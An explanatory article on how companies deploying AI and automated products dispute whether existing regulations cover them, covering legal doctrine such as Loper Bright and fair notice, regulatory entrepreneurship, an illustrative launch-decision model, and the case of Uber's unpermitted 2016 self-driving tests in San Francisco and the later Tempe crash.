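# AI developers contesting whether existing regulations cover their deployments

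## What it means to dispute whether a rule applies

A coverage dispute is a disagreement over whether a rule applies to a company or product at all. Companies deploying AI systems have raised such disputes repeatedly since 2016, when Uber ran self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California's regulator said it needed. Makers of hiring software and chatbots, and builders of AI data centres, have since argued that employment law, professional licensing or air permit rules do not apply to them. Many of these companies put their product into public use before a regulator or court had settled whether a rule covered it. For some, changing the law is a significant part of the business plan, a strategy that the legal scholars Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry call regulatory entrepreneurship.

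### Coverage, breach and validity

Suppose a company puts forty knee-high delivery robots on a city's sidewalks. State law requires a permit for any "vehicle" on a public way and limits speed to six miles an hour wherever people walk. The state transport department objects.

The company disputes coverage if it replies that a knee-high robot is not a vehicle. If it replies that its robots never went faster than five miles an hour, it accepts that the speed limit applies but denies breaking it. It might also dispute the rule's validity by arguing that the department had no power to write it. One validity argument is preemption, the claim that a higher level of government has overridden a lower one's rule. The federal vehicle safety statute, compiled in the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2013), has a preemption clause. Where a federal standard governs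 some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may keep its own standard on that aspect only if it is identical to the federal one.

A company that defeats a claim of breach resolves one incident, but a company that shows the rule does not cover it escapes every duty in the rule, including duties nobody has yet accused it of neglecting. Competitors with similar products can then use the same argument. A successful challenge to the rule itself can invalidate it for everyone. Lawyers often plead all three arguments together, so a company may say in one filing that the rule does not apply and that it complied anyway.

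### Reading a scope provision

A law's scope provision sets out whom and what the law covers, usually through definitions and exemptions. Suppose the robot statute defines a "vehicle" as a device that moves under mechanical power and that its maker built primarily for use on public ways, and an "operator" as the person who directs its movement. The permit requirement applies to operators in the state, and wheelchairs are exempt.

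The robot moves under mechanical power, so whether the definition covers it depends on the word "primarily". The company has a case if the maker designed the robot for warehouses and only later sent it outdoors. Congress used the same word in the federal statute, which defines a motor vehicle as one "manufactured primarily for use on public streets, roads, and highways" and excludes vehicles that run only on rails. That wording plainly covers a driverless taxi but might not cover a sidewalk robot.

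A dispute can also be about whom the rule regulates. The person who "directs" the robot could be the company's remote supervisor, the restaurant that dispatched it, or the developer of the navigation software. Legislators sometimes settle this question in advance. In the federal statute, "manufacturer" includes anyone who imports vehicles for resale, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by arguing that an overseas factory made them.

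Whether a law applies can depend on territory if the supervisors are in another country. Some laws depend on where a company acts and others on where the effects fall. Under the statute of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, either can be enough. In a memo on its powers, the FTC (2025) explains that it can pursue unfair or deceptive practices in foreign commerce if they are likely to cause reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States, or if material conduct took place there.

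The last point of dispute is whether an exemption applies. The robot is clearly not a wheelchair, but exemptions can be broad and old. The FTC's general investigative power doesn't cover banks, federal credit unions or common carriers (businesses that carry goods, passengers or messages for the public at large), and a company with a new product may argue that it belongs to such a category. The company needs to win on only one of these points to avoid the rule.

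### Permission before launch and checks after it

Under prior approval, a company needs a permit or licence before it may operate. While the question of coverage is open, a company that applies for the permit has to wait, paying its engineers and earning nothing from the product. A company that denies coverage and launches earns money from its robots and shifts the burden to the department, which has to gather evidence and perhaps go to court to stop them. Meanwhile, pedestrians bear whatever risk the permit system was meant to control.

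Under self-certification, which the US uses for car safety, the maker declares that its product meets the rules and the regulator checks afterwards. NHTSA (2020) explained that it does not approve vehicles before sale; it typically buys new vehicles that their makers have already certified and tests them. The maker must take "reasonable care" and certify that the vehicle meets all *applicable* standards, and it may rely on simulation or engineering analysis instead of the official test. The maker therefore decides first which standards apply, and the agency has to discover any mistake.

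An exemption is official permission to depart from a rule that does apply, often with conditions or a cap on the number of units. For example, the federal brake standard requires a foot control, and NHTSA's position in 2020 was that a maker could not certify a car without a brake pedal. The maker had to seek an exemption unless the agency first changed the standard. An applicant for an exemption normally concedes that the rule applies and must wait for a decision, much as under prior approval. A company with a plausible argument that the rule does not apply therefore has a commercial reason to make that argument before asking for an exemption.

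### Who settles the question

The agency that administers a rule is usually the first to say whether it applies, in a letter, a public notice or a formal complaint. The agency may later change its position, as NHTSA did in a 2020 notice that withdrew part of an interpretation it had given Google in 2016. If the agency brings a case internally, an administrative law judge at the agency may hear it, and the agency's leaders or an appeals board may review the result. The company can then go to court. A legislature can end the dispute by rewriting the definition, although the new wording generally applies only to what companies do afterwards.

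For forty years, the Chevron framework, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case, gave federal agencies an advantage in court. A judge first asked whether Congress had clearly settled the point. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if the judge preferred another. The Supreme Court overruled Chevron on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that an agency's views can still persuade a judge, particularly if they are thorough and consistent over time, but cannot bind one. Congress can still give an agency discretion by empowering it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate". The judge then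 checks only that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. Past decisions that upheld agency actions under Chevron remain precedent.

*Loper Bright* concerns federal courts and federal statutes. State courts follow their own rules on deference, which matters because many of the permit and licensing rules in AI disputes are state rules.

Coverage disputes fit the new scheme awkwardly because many depend on facts as much as on the meaning of words. In 1944 the Supreme Court accepted a labour board's finding that newsboys were "employees" of Hearst Publications and so could bargain collectively. Three years earlier it had left an agency to decide whether a railroad that burned coal and had contracts with several mines was a coal "producer". The *Loper Bright* majority said that in both cases applying the word was closely tied to the agency's fact-finding. The Congressional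 Research Service calls the line between such fact-bound decisions and pure interpretation murky. A department that documents in detail how the delivery robots work, who steers them and where they go may therefore still get some deference, at least on the facts.

*Loper Bright*'s effect on results is hard to determine. In *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, an analysis for the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform, Goodwin and Holm (2026) counted 91 lower-court cases from the 14 months after the decision. Courts agreed with the agency's reading in 52 of them, or 57 percent; an earlier study had put the figure under Chevron at 77 percent. Much depended on how the judge classified the statute. Agencies won 16 of the 18 cases where the court found that Congress had given them discretion, but only four of the 19 where the court thought the text was clear.

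The fall from 77 to 57 percent may partly reflect which cases people chose to bring, since a change in the law alters who thinks a lawsuit is worth the money. *Deference Realities* (2026), a study of judicial deference and litigation outcomes, found no consistent association between the deference rules in force and agencies' success in court. Independent review also does not always favour the challenger. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), opponents attacked a firearms agency's rule as invalid, but the underlying dispute was whether the Gun Control Act of 1968 covered kits of weapon parts. The Supreme Court held that the agency could regulate them. According to SCOTUSblog, the justices read the statute for themselves and then treated the agency's consistent view as evidence that they had read it correctly. A company has certainly gained a federal judge who will consider its reading of a definition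 without deferring to the agency's.

### Fair notice

A company that disputes whether a rule applies to it and loses may still avoid punishment under the principle of fair notice, which bars the government from penalising someone under a rule whose meaning they could not reasonably have known. The leading example is an eight-year dispute over $25,000.

General Electric ran a shop in Georgia that dismantled old electrical transformers contaminated with PCBs, which are toxic and very persistent chemicals. The shop rinsed the transformers with solvent, and federal regulations required it to burn the dirty solvent. In March 1987 it began distilling the solvent first, immediately burning the contaminated residue and reusing the clean part. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that distillation was itself a form of "disposal" that its regulations did not permit, and an administrative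 law judge and the agency's appeals board agreed. In *General Electric Company v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Tatel (1995) wrote for a federal appeals court in Washington that the agency's reading was permissible. The court still threw out the finding of liability and the fine, because a reader of the regulations would not have guessed that "disposal" included distillation.

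The test in that opinion is whether a company acting in good faith could identify the agency's standards with "ascertainable certainty" from the regulations and the agency's other public statements. But Tatel wrote that if an agency tells a company it needs a permit and the company goes ahead without one, the warning counts as notice and the court will enforce a finding of liability, provided the agency's reading is permissible. The defence is therefore strongest before the regulator has said anything, which gives a company some reason not to ask. It also protects only against punishment for past conduct, so the EPA would have won if it had simply told General Electric to stop distilling.

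In 1995, courts deferred heavily to agencies' readings of their own regulations, under a separate doctrine from *Chevron*, which concerned statutes. The effect of *Loper Bright* on that doctrine was still unsettled at the end of 2024.

### The enforcement steps

A cease-and-desist letter is a regulator's written demand that a company stop a practice. It usually carries no penalty of its own, but it puts the company on notice. A cease-and-desist *order* is stronger. The FTC can issue one after a formal hearing. The order generally becomes binding 60 days after the company receives it, and each violation can then bring a civil penalty.

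An information order compels a company to answer written questions, sometimes under oath, so a knowingly false answer can be an offence. NHTSA's regulation *General or special orders* lets the agency demand reports or written answers from any company, and the agency's chief counsel issues the orders that require an oath. A regulator can use such orders to find out who controls a product and how it works before taking a position on whether a rule covers it.

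An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop. The FTC can ask for a preliminary one while its own case is still running. If the court orders a company that has already launched to withdraw its product, further delay hurts the company, because the product stays off the market until someone finally decides whether the rule applies. A regulator can achieve a similar effect without a court by suspending a company's permit. If the company denies needing a permit and never applied for one, the regulator has nothing to suspend unless the company holds another licence under its authority.

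Federal agencies' power to impose fines has recently been in doubt. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the securities regulator could not impose penalties for fraud in its own in-house proceedings, because the accused had a right to a jury. On June 4, 2026, in a case about how telephone carriers handled customers' location data, the Court let the communications regulator's penalty orders stand. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that these orders differ because nobody has to pay them until the Justice Department wins a jury trial, in which the agency's legal and factual conclusions get no deference. A company facing such an order can refuse to pay and, if the government sues, argue again that the rule does not cover it.

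A settlement can end a case without resolving whether the rule applied. Companies can settle with the FTC without admitting liability, even when they agree to change their products and accept years of supervision.

### Five kinds of argument

The operator of the delivery robots could contest coverage in five ways, and AI developers have used versions of each:

- The product falls outside the definition: a knee-high robot is not a "vehicle".
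- Someone else is the regulated party: the restaurant that sends the robot out is its operator.
- The law stops at the border: the company and its remote supervisors are abroad.
- The tool is too general to be covered: the robot is an all-purpose machine that customers happen to use for deliveries.
- The installation is only temporary: the robots are on a three-month trial, and the permit rule is for permanent services.

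## Why companies launch before the question is settled

A company that doubts whether a permit rule covers its product can ask the regulator or a court before it launches. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) explains why some companies launch first, drawing on examples such as Uber, Airbnb and Tesla. The account predates the current generation of AI products and fits some AI developers much better than others.

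### Changing the law as part of the business plan

Ordinary lobbying usually protects a business that is already legal and profitable. American carmakers have long lobbied against fuel-efficiency rules, but they weren't founded on a plan to legalize carmaking. A regulatory entrepreneur enters a line of business knowing that the law has to change for it to succeed. Tesla's founders decided from the beginning to sell cars directly to buyers, although many states required sales through independent dealers. Google started its self-driving project expecting to persuade states to allow the cars on their roads.

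A company practising regulatory arbitrage changes the form of a transaction, but not its substance, to get better treatment under existing law. A delivery-robot company would be doing this if it split its fleet among ten subsidiaries to stay below a permit threshold. If it instead sent out the whole fleet and campaigned for a law exempting robots, it would be a regulatory entrepreneur. Simmons (2018), in a review for Jotwell, notes that the two can be hard to tell apart in practice. A regulatory entrepreneur may not need a new statute. Pollman and Barry point out that a regulator's credible promise not to enforce a rule helps the company as much as an amendment would.

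The companies studied typically began in a legal grey area, sometimes one they had created themselves. When a rule's wording seemed to prohibit a product, the company could argue that legislators never had the product in mind because the technology did not yet exist. The company was not mainly concerned with whether that reading was correct.

Companies then tried to grow "too big to ban". The fantasy sports companies DraftKings and FanDuel each spent more than $100 million on television advertising, though neither had proved profitable. When New York's attorney general told them to stop operating there in November 2015, both pointed to their hundreds of thousands of customers in the state. Companies also mobilized their users politically, as Uber did through its app in disputes over taxi rules. When San Francisco voted on limits to short-term rentals in 2015, Airbnb ran an $8.4 million campaign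 in which more than 2,000 volunteers knocked on 285,000 doors. Voters rejected the limits by ten points.

Some of this behaviour reflects a belief in permissionless innovation, the idea that people should be free to release new products without prior approval and that the law should deal with harms as they appear. The law already treats most software this way, because no agency licenses new apps. Conflict arises when developers expect the same in transport or medicine, where prior approval is common. A company can hold this belief without launching first, for example by applying for a permit while arguing that nobody should need one. The practice also predates the companies Pollman and Barry describe. In *Strategic Law Avoidance Using the Internet* (2017), the legal scholar Tim Wu traced about twenty years of internet businesses challenging the law.

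### How well AI developers fit the pattern

Pollman and Barry expect the strategy to work best for a well-funded company that can add users quickly and reach them directly, with a product that appeals to both affluent and ordinary people. A chatbot developer can add users quickly because it does not need local branches, and it can message them through its app. Robotaxi companies also have an app, but they need vehicles and depots in each city. A hiring-software vendor sells to employers, and the applicants it screens have little reason to defend it. Most customers of an AI data centre live outside the area where it operates.

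Mass appeal is harder for AI developers to claim. Airbnb's advertisements could feature hosts who needed the income, whereas Google's self-driving cars were already raising fears of lost jobs in 2016. *For AI, the Worm Has Turned*, a newsletter for founders from the investment firm Tusk Ventures, treats negative public sentiment towards AI as a fact of business. It advises companies to promote new standards that, ideally, only their own product meets. This is an investor's view, not a poll, but it is very different from advising companies to rely on a loyal public.

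OpenAI has used rivalry with China as a substitute for popular support. A company can cite that rivalry to national officials without mobilising its users. Tech.co's *OpenAI Asks Trump for Relief From State AI Regulations* quotes OpenAI's argument about fair use, the copyright doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. OpenAI wrote that the AI race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers had unfettered access to data and American companies lacked fair use.

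The type of penalty also affects the decision to launch. A company can treat a modest civil fine as a cost of business, but not prison for its executives. Some states make it a felony to run an unlicensed money-transfer business, and Pollman and Barry report that this made mobile payment companies more cautious. The threat to AI developers varies by field. Practising medicine without a licence can be a crime, while breaching an FTC order usually leads to a civil penalty.

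Approval procedures can lead companies to operate where the rules are unclear. In interviews for *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), founders of AI start-ups described the approval process of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, as needlessly burdensome and sometimes unscientific. Some looked for loopholes and published their models' results in journals to show that their products were legitimate. They were more willing to protect privacy, even where no strict law yet required it, because they agreed with the aim.

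Pollman and Barry also expect companies to do better against state and local rules than national ones. Local campaigns are cheaper, and a company can start in the places most receptive to it. Robotaxi operators can do this, but a chatbot is usually available in every state at once. OpenAI had long urged a single national framework that would override state rules, according to PYMNTS. In March 2025 its policy chief, Chris Lehane, suggested that companies that voluntarily let a federal institute review their models could receive liability protection and preemption of state rules, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Lehane later promoted "reverse federalism", which Gizmodo's *OpenAI wants to rewrite its Washington playbook with reverse federalism strategy* describes as passing similar laws in enough states to approximate a national one. Both plans involve lobbying over future rules, which a company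 can do without defying existing ones.

AI developers are worst at meeting the last legal condition, which is staying out of court. Judges, especially federal judges with life tenure, have little reason to care how many people like a product. The file-sharing service Napster and the television streaming service Aereo both lost federal copyright cases and went bankrupt. AI developers also face copyright claims. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to the largest known copyright settlement, and class actions against OpenAI and Microsoft continue, according to *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026). A rich company can survive a legal defeat that would put a start-up out of business, but its users cannot make plaintiffs drop their claims.

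Pollman and Barry expected start-ups to be the first to launch before the legal question was settled, because they have no established business to endanger. The largest AI developers now have established businesses, and they do not always launch before talking to the government. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that OpenAI negotiated with the federal government before the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model, although the administration described its executive order's provisions as voluntary.

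### An illustrative decision model

A simple inequality shows how these conditions combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of any company's finances. Launching first pays if

**V × T + (1 − q) × W > q × (F + L)**

- V is the monthly gain from being on the market, including growth in users as well as revenue.
- T is the number of months until enforcement binds.
- q is the chance that a regulator or court finally rejects the company's reading of the rule.
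- W is the extra gain from having launched early if the reading is accepted.
- F is the penalty if it is rejected.
- L is the loss of later permission or trust if it is rejected.

The company keeps V × T whichever way the ruling goes. The other terms depend on the ruling, so each is multiplied by the probability of the ruling that would produce it. The calculation assigns waiting a value of zero.

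Suppose a robot company gains $2 million a month and expects 12 months to pass before enforcement takes effect. It puts q at 0.6, so it thinks it will probably lose. W is $10 million, F is $5 million and L is $20 million. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what happens when the regulator changes one thing at a time.

| Case | Expected gain | Expected loss | Does launching first pay? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
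| Starting point | 24 + 4 = 28 | 0.6 × 25 = 15 | Yes, by 13 |
| Penalty raised from 5 to 30 | 24 + 4 = 28 | 0.6 × 50 = 30 | No, by 2 |
| Enforcement binds after 4 months | 8 + 4 = 12 | 0.6 × 25 = 15 | No, by 3 |

Launching would stop being profitable if the penalty rose more than fivefold, to about $26.7 million, or if T fell below five and a half months. In general, cutting T by one month has the same effect as raising the penalty by V ÷ q, which here is $3.3 million. Shortening T therefore matters most when a company is earning or growing quickly, particularly if it has a fair chance of winning.

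A larger fine may be the easier remedy when a company gains little each month. If V falls to $0.3 million and L to $5 million, and the other numbers stay the same, the expected gain is $7.6 million and the expected loss is $6 million. Raising the penalty from $5 million to $8 million would make the expected loss larger than the expected gain. Without a larger fine, the regulator would have to cut the 12 months to fewer than seven.

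Larger fines and faster enforcement both have limits. A start-up cannot pay more than it owns, so raising the fine above that amount adds no deterrence, though faster enforcement still does. A company that is almost certain to win will launch even if enforcement is immediate. The regulator can change q by stating clearly that the rule applies, if the text supports that reading. This warning also makes F more credible because it weakens a later fair-notice defence.

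The terms also affect one another. If a company grows too big to ban, a longer T lowers q, so delay is worth more than the monthly gain alone. Fines that accumulate make delay worth less. In the first example, a penalty above $3.3 million per month of operation would make every extra month a net loss. The inequality leaves out harm to others, such as a pedestrian injured by a robot, so a launch that is profitable for the company may still be bad for the public.

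### Whether launching first is wrong

Hughes argues in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law* that the strategy is presumptively unethical in a democracy. Every business expects others to respect its property, including bank accounts and leases that exist only because the law defines them. Market regulations are part of the same system because they set the terms on which companies may use their property to compete. A company that insists on its own legal rights while ignoring its competitors' is therefore making an unfair demand, and Hughes compares this to theft.

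Hughes argues that a company must obey a rule if the company relies on large or complex property rights, reasonable people can defend the rule in good faith, and the political process gives the company a real chance to change it. He does not require the democracy to be a good one, because a company that can afford lobbyists can get a hearing even where ordinary citizens cannot, and so has no excuse for going around the process. When people do go around it, a determined minority can defeat a majority. For example, if one resident in ten ignores a hard-to-police limit on short-term rentals, the other nine cannot keep the limit working by winning a vote. Hughes makes an exception for plainly unjust laws, such as those imposing racial segregation.

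Hughes's objection is weakest at the start of a coverage dispute. He concedes that Uber may have been justified in starting in Philadelphia while it was unclear whether the taxi rules applied, though not in continuing after a court ruled that they did. He does not say what a company owes others while the question is unsettled. This gap is serious if, as Pollman and Barry believe, a motivated company can deliberately create the uncertainty. Hughes also focuses on legal rights to resources and sets other harms aside, so an objection to putting an unapproved robot among pedestrians needs another basis, such as the wrong of exposing people to a risk they never accepted.

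Kang (2024), in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking*, sees democratic value in the same behaviour. If a company has to wait for permission, regulators and incumbents may block its product before the public has tried it. Launching first lets people try the product and forces officials to decide, in front of voters, whether an old rule still makes sense. Kang thinks this is especially useful when the rule mainly protects existing firms from competition.

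The public can also turn against the company. Bird and Lime put scooters on city streets without local authorisation and asked riders to lobby for them. Many residents found the scooters a nuisance, and cities restricted them. In New York, complaints about rents and noisy visitors turned opinion against Airbnb, and the city began enforcing the rules strictly.

Kang accepts that this feedback works only when the government is the enforcer, and that well-funded companies are hardly underdogs. The feedback also depends on what people can observe. Anyone could see a scooter blocking a sidewalk, but a job applicant may never learn that software rejected her. Pollman and Barry add that popular support is poor evidence for changing the law when people lack information or when the burdens fall on another community. For example, a chatbot's users may be very happy with it while people living near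 its data centre breathe the exhaust.

Kang argues persuasively that a launch can inform a democratic decision, but the company does not have to accept the public's answer. Austin voters rejected the position of Uber and Lyft by 56 to 44 percent in 2016, and the companies later obtained a state law that overrode the city's rules.

### Old rules and slow exemptions

Companies also defend launching first on the practical grounds that old rules fit new products badly and exemptions can take years. The federal brake standard fits poorly, for example, because a driverless car has no one to press the pedal. Wu and Liu (2021), of the AI start-up PerceptIn, complained in *Dilemma of the Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Landscape* that complex and varying procedures favour large technology firms, which can afford to deal with them.

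The argument that existing rules fit AI poorly is strongest for detailed technical standards. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that new technology should rarely require legal change, because good law is general enough to last. A ban on deceiving consumers, for example, can apply to a chatbot without amendment. A poor fit is a reason to amend a rule or grant an exemption, but it doesn't prove that the rule doesn't apply.

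Some of the industry's opposition has little to do with old rules. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* points out that large parts of the industry fought California's SB 1047, a bill about advanced AI models, even though its documentation and review requirements applied only to the largest companies.

The companies' better argument is that regulators are slow. A start-up may run out of money before it gets an answer, and an agency that takes years to decide gives applicants a reason to look for another route. But the agency may need some of that time to understand a product its maker knows far better, and Simmons prefers careful delay to a hasty, uninformed decision. Slow decisions on exemptions also cannot justify every kind of launch. A company that tells the regulator how it reads the rule, starts with a small trial and stops if a court disagrees has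 a much stronger defence than one that expands as fast as it can so that it can't be stopped.

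## Test permits for self-driving cars with a human at the wheel

In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars into service in San Francisco without a test permit, and stopped a week later. California required a permit to test an "autonomous vehicle", and Uber argued that a car that needs a person to watch it does not count as one. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) disagreed. Tesla has since had more success with a similar argument about its own driving software.

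### Uber's week in San Francisco

On December 14, 2016, Uber began sending self-driving Volvo SUVs to some San Francisco customers who had ordered an ordinary ride. A driver and an engineer sat in front, ready to take over. Fortune's *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reported that people had seen the cars around the city since at least September.

In its launch announcement, Uber acknowledged a "debate" over whether it needed a permit and said it had concluded that it did not need one, because its cars were not ready to drive without someone monitoring them. It praised Pittsburgh, where it had run a similar pilot since September, along with Arizona, Nevada and Florida, and said it hoped California would take the same view.

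The DMV's chief counsel replied the same day in a letter to Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving group. The letter, reprinted in Quartz's *California’s DMV says Uber “must cease” operating its self-driving cars* (2016), called the service illegal until Uber had a permit and threatened to seek an injunction. Twenty companies already held permits, covering 130 cars and more than 480 test drivers. As evidence that Uber was testing, the DMV quoted the company's announcement, which described the rides as a way to improve the technology "through real-world operations".

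A permit for Uber's sixteen cars would have cost only $200. The 2014 testing rules, reproduced in Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014), set a fee of $150 for up to ten cars and 20 drivers, plus $50 for each further batch. The rules also defined "manufacturer" to include anyone who installs autonomous technology in a vehicle, so Uber could not say that Volvo was the regulated party.

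The other duties were heavier. A permit holder needed $5 million in insurance or equivalent security and a training programme for its test drivers. It had to report crashes within ten days and file a yearly account of its disengagements, the occasions when the technology failed or the driver had to take over for safety. These reports became public, as Thanawala (2016) pointed out in the Associated Press article *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*. Waymo, Google's self-driving company, had disclosed 29 accidents since 2010, while Uber, which had no permit, disclosed nothing to the state.

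On Friday, December 16, Levandowski publicly refused, telling reporters that Uber could not "sign up for regulation for something we are not doing" (*Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*). He denied that the company wanted to avoid reporting accidents. Fortune's *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016) quotes him as saying that disclosure was important to building trust but that the regulation did not apply. The same day, the state attorney general's office wrote to him that it would go to court unless Uber removed the cars immediately (Neri and Tigno, 2016, *'Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber*).

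By then a bystander's video of an Uber Volvo running a red light had reached the local news. Uber blamed human error and suspended the driver. It later said the incident showed why its cars needed constant monitoring, and argued that they therefore needed no permit. The head of the city's bicycle coalition said the car had twice turned right dangerously across a bike lane during a test ride before the launch. Uber said it had told its operators to take the wheel for such turns.

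The dispute ended on December 21, when the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars and Uber took them off the road. KQED, the local public broadcaster, could not establish which happened first, but *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations* (Schneider, 2016) quotes a statement in which Uber gave the revocation as its reason for stopping. The DMV offered to issue a permit within 72 hours of a complete application, and its director promised to help personally, but Uber declined.

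### What "capability" means

California's statute, as LegiScan reproduces it, defines autonomous technology by its "capability to drive a vehicle without the active physical control or monitoring" of a human operator. It defines an autonomous vehicle as one with that technology built in. The statute excludes cars with driver-assistance systems, such as adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, if those systems cannot drive the car without human control or monitoring.

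Uber took "capability" to mean the ability to do all of the driving safely. Its cars could not cross San Francisco without someone to handle construction zones and awkward turns, so Uber argued that they lacked this capability and should be classed as driver-assistance systems. The red-light and bike-lane incidents support Uber's claim that the cars could not drive safely on their own.

"Autonomous" can also describe what the equipment is able to do. The Volvos could steer, brake and decide to change lanes by themselves, even if it was unwise to leave them unsupervised. The DMV's regulations support this reading. They count a car as autonomous "whether or not the technology is engaged", so the definition depends on the equipment rather than on how someone uses it on a given trip. They also require a test driver to either control the car physically or monitor it actively, which would seem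 to make little sense if a car that needs monitoring could not be autonomous.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who had followed the drafting of the statute, called Uber's argument "textually plausible but contextually untenable" in Robohub's *Uber must follow California's laws* (2016). Developers test a car to achieve or demonstrate the capability in the definition. On Uber's reading, Smith wrote, the testing rules would not have covered any vehicle being tested when the legislature acted, or any tested since. Uber's reading would also, perversely, give a developer a stronger claim to exemption if its prototype drove worse.

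Techdirt's *Uber And California DMV Fight Over Definition Of Self-Driving Cars* (2016) sided with Uber, arguing that a regulator should apply the plain wording of its rules evenly and that the DMV might be stretching them after the fact. The complaint has some force because the problem was already known. In Stanford CIS's *Uber self-driving cars hit the streets of San Francisco*, Smith recalled discussing the same argument when California was drafting the law in 2012, and the DMV was revising the definition in a draft dated September 30, 2016.

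No court ruled on Uber's reading. A judge who considered the statute and regulations together would probably have rejected it, but the text was unclear enough that a fine for driving before December 14 would have been hard to defend. After the DMV's letter, Uber could no longer claim that it lacked fair notice, at least under the federal test in the General Electric case.

### Autopilot and the levels of automation

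Uber's better argument was that the DMV was applying its rules inconsistently. Thousands of Bay Area drivers were using Tesla's Autopilot, which also steers and brakes while a person supervises, and the DMV did not ask for test permits for those cars. Levandowski said Uber had asked the DMV what the difference was and had received no answer.

Smith answered that Uber called its cars self-driving and ran them to develop the technology, while people drove Teslas mainly to get somewhere. Tesla also held its own test permit. Smith conceded that the line between testing and ordinary use was blurry and would become blurrier as makers changed their cars' software remotely.

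SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels by how the system and the person divide the work.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises at all times |
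| 3 | Drives in limited conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives in limited conditions and can stop safely by itself | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

The California DMV's September draft, *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), would have equated "autonomous vehicle" with Levels 3, 4 and 5. Settling the argument would also have required SAE's rule for assigning levels, because Uber could have replied that a car under constant supervision is at Level 2. SAE assigns a level by what the maker designs the system to do, so a prototype meant to drive without a human is at Level 4 even while a test driver watches it. Uber was developing its Volvos to replace drivers, which puts them at Level 4, whereas Autopilot was a Level 2 product.

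This approach is weak because the maker knows its own intentions best and can describe them to suit itself. A company can call its software Level 2 as long as it tells drivers to pay attention, even if it advertises the same software as a step towards a driverless car.

### Why the DMV revoked the registrations

To get an injunction, the state would have had to persuade a judge that the definition covered Uber's cars, which was the uncertain part of its case. The DMV could not suspend Uber's test permit because Uber did not have one. But the DMV also issues registrations, which every car on a public road needs, whether or not it drives itself.

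The testing rules required an autonomous vehicle's registration card to identify it as one. Uber's cards did not, so the DMV declared that it had issued them improperly, according to a statement reprinted in Etopia News' *California DMV revokes Uber's driverless cars' registrations* (2016). This reasoning assumed that the cars were autonomous, which was the point in dispute. Even so, after the revocation Uber would have had to sue to get its cars back on the road and leave them parked in the meantime.

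Smith had listed revocation among the state's options two days earlier. Revocation worked because Uber owned a small fleet. It would be far harder to use against software in customers' cars, because the DMV would have to take thousands of private owners' cars off the road to act against one company. It also had no effect outside California.

### Arizona and the Tempe crash

Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which had fewer rules for autonomous vehicles. Fortune (2017) reported that by March 8, 2017, twelve weeks after the launch, Uber had also obtained California's $150 permit, joining 26 other companies. Uber therefore took one week to comply, counting to the withdrawal, or about three months, counting to the permit.

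On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber Volvo driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path, and Uber had not designed it to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, so the operator was the last safeguard, and she was looking at her phone. Uber had already cut the crew from two people to one.

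The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

The crash undermines Uber's 2016 claim, made by Levandowski, that monitoring by highly trained operators made its cars "no different than any other car on the road today". People who watch a machine drive well for hours tend to stop paying attention, and Uber had no adequate way to prevent that.

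It is much weaker evidence that a California permit would have saved Herzberg. The DMV approved any application that met the formal requirements, without examining how well the cars drove, and its 2014 rules required only one test driver. Uber held a valid California permit on the night of the crash. Disengagement reports from Arizona might have shown officials how often operators had to step in, but it is unclear whether anyone would have acted on them. The NTSB's criticism of Arizona supports closer supervision of testing in general, but not specifically the paperwork Uber refused to file in San Francisco.

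The crash also leaves the meaning of "capability" unsettled. The Volvo kept driving while nobody watched, which in one sense is what the definition describes. But it then killed someone, and Uber could have cited the death as proof that the car was not capable of driving without monitoring.

### Tesla in California

Tesla sells software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can steer, brake and change lanes on ordinary streets. It classifies the software as Level 2 driver assistance because the driver must stay attentive. Tesla logged no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, according to state records cited in Particle.news' *Tesla Sues California DMV to Overturn Autopilot Ad Ruling* (2026), although its customers used the software there throughout the year.

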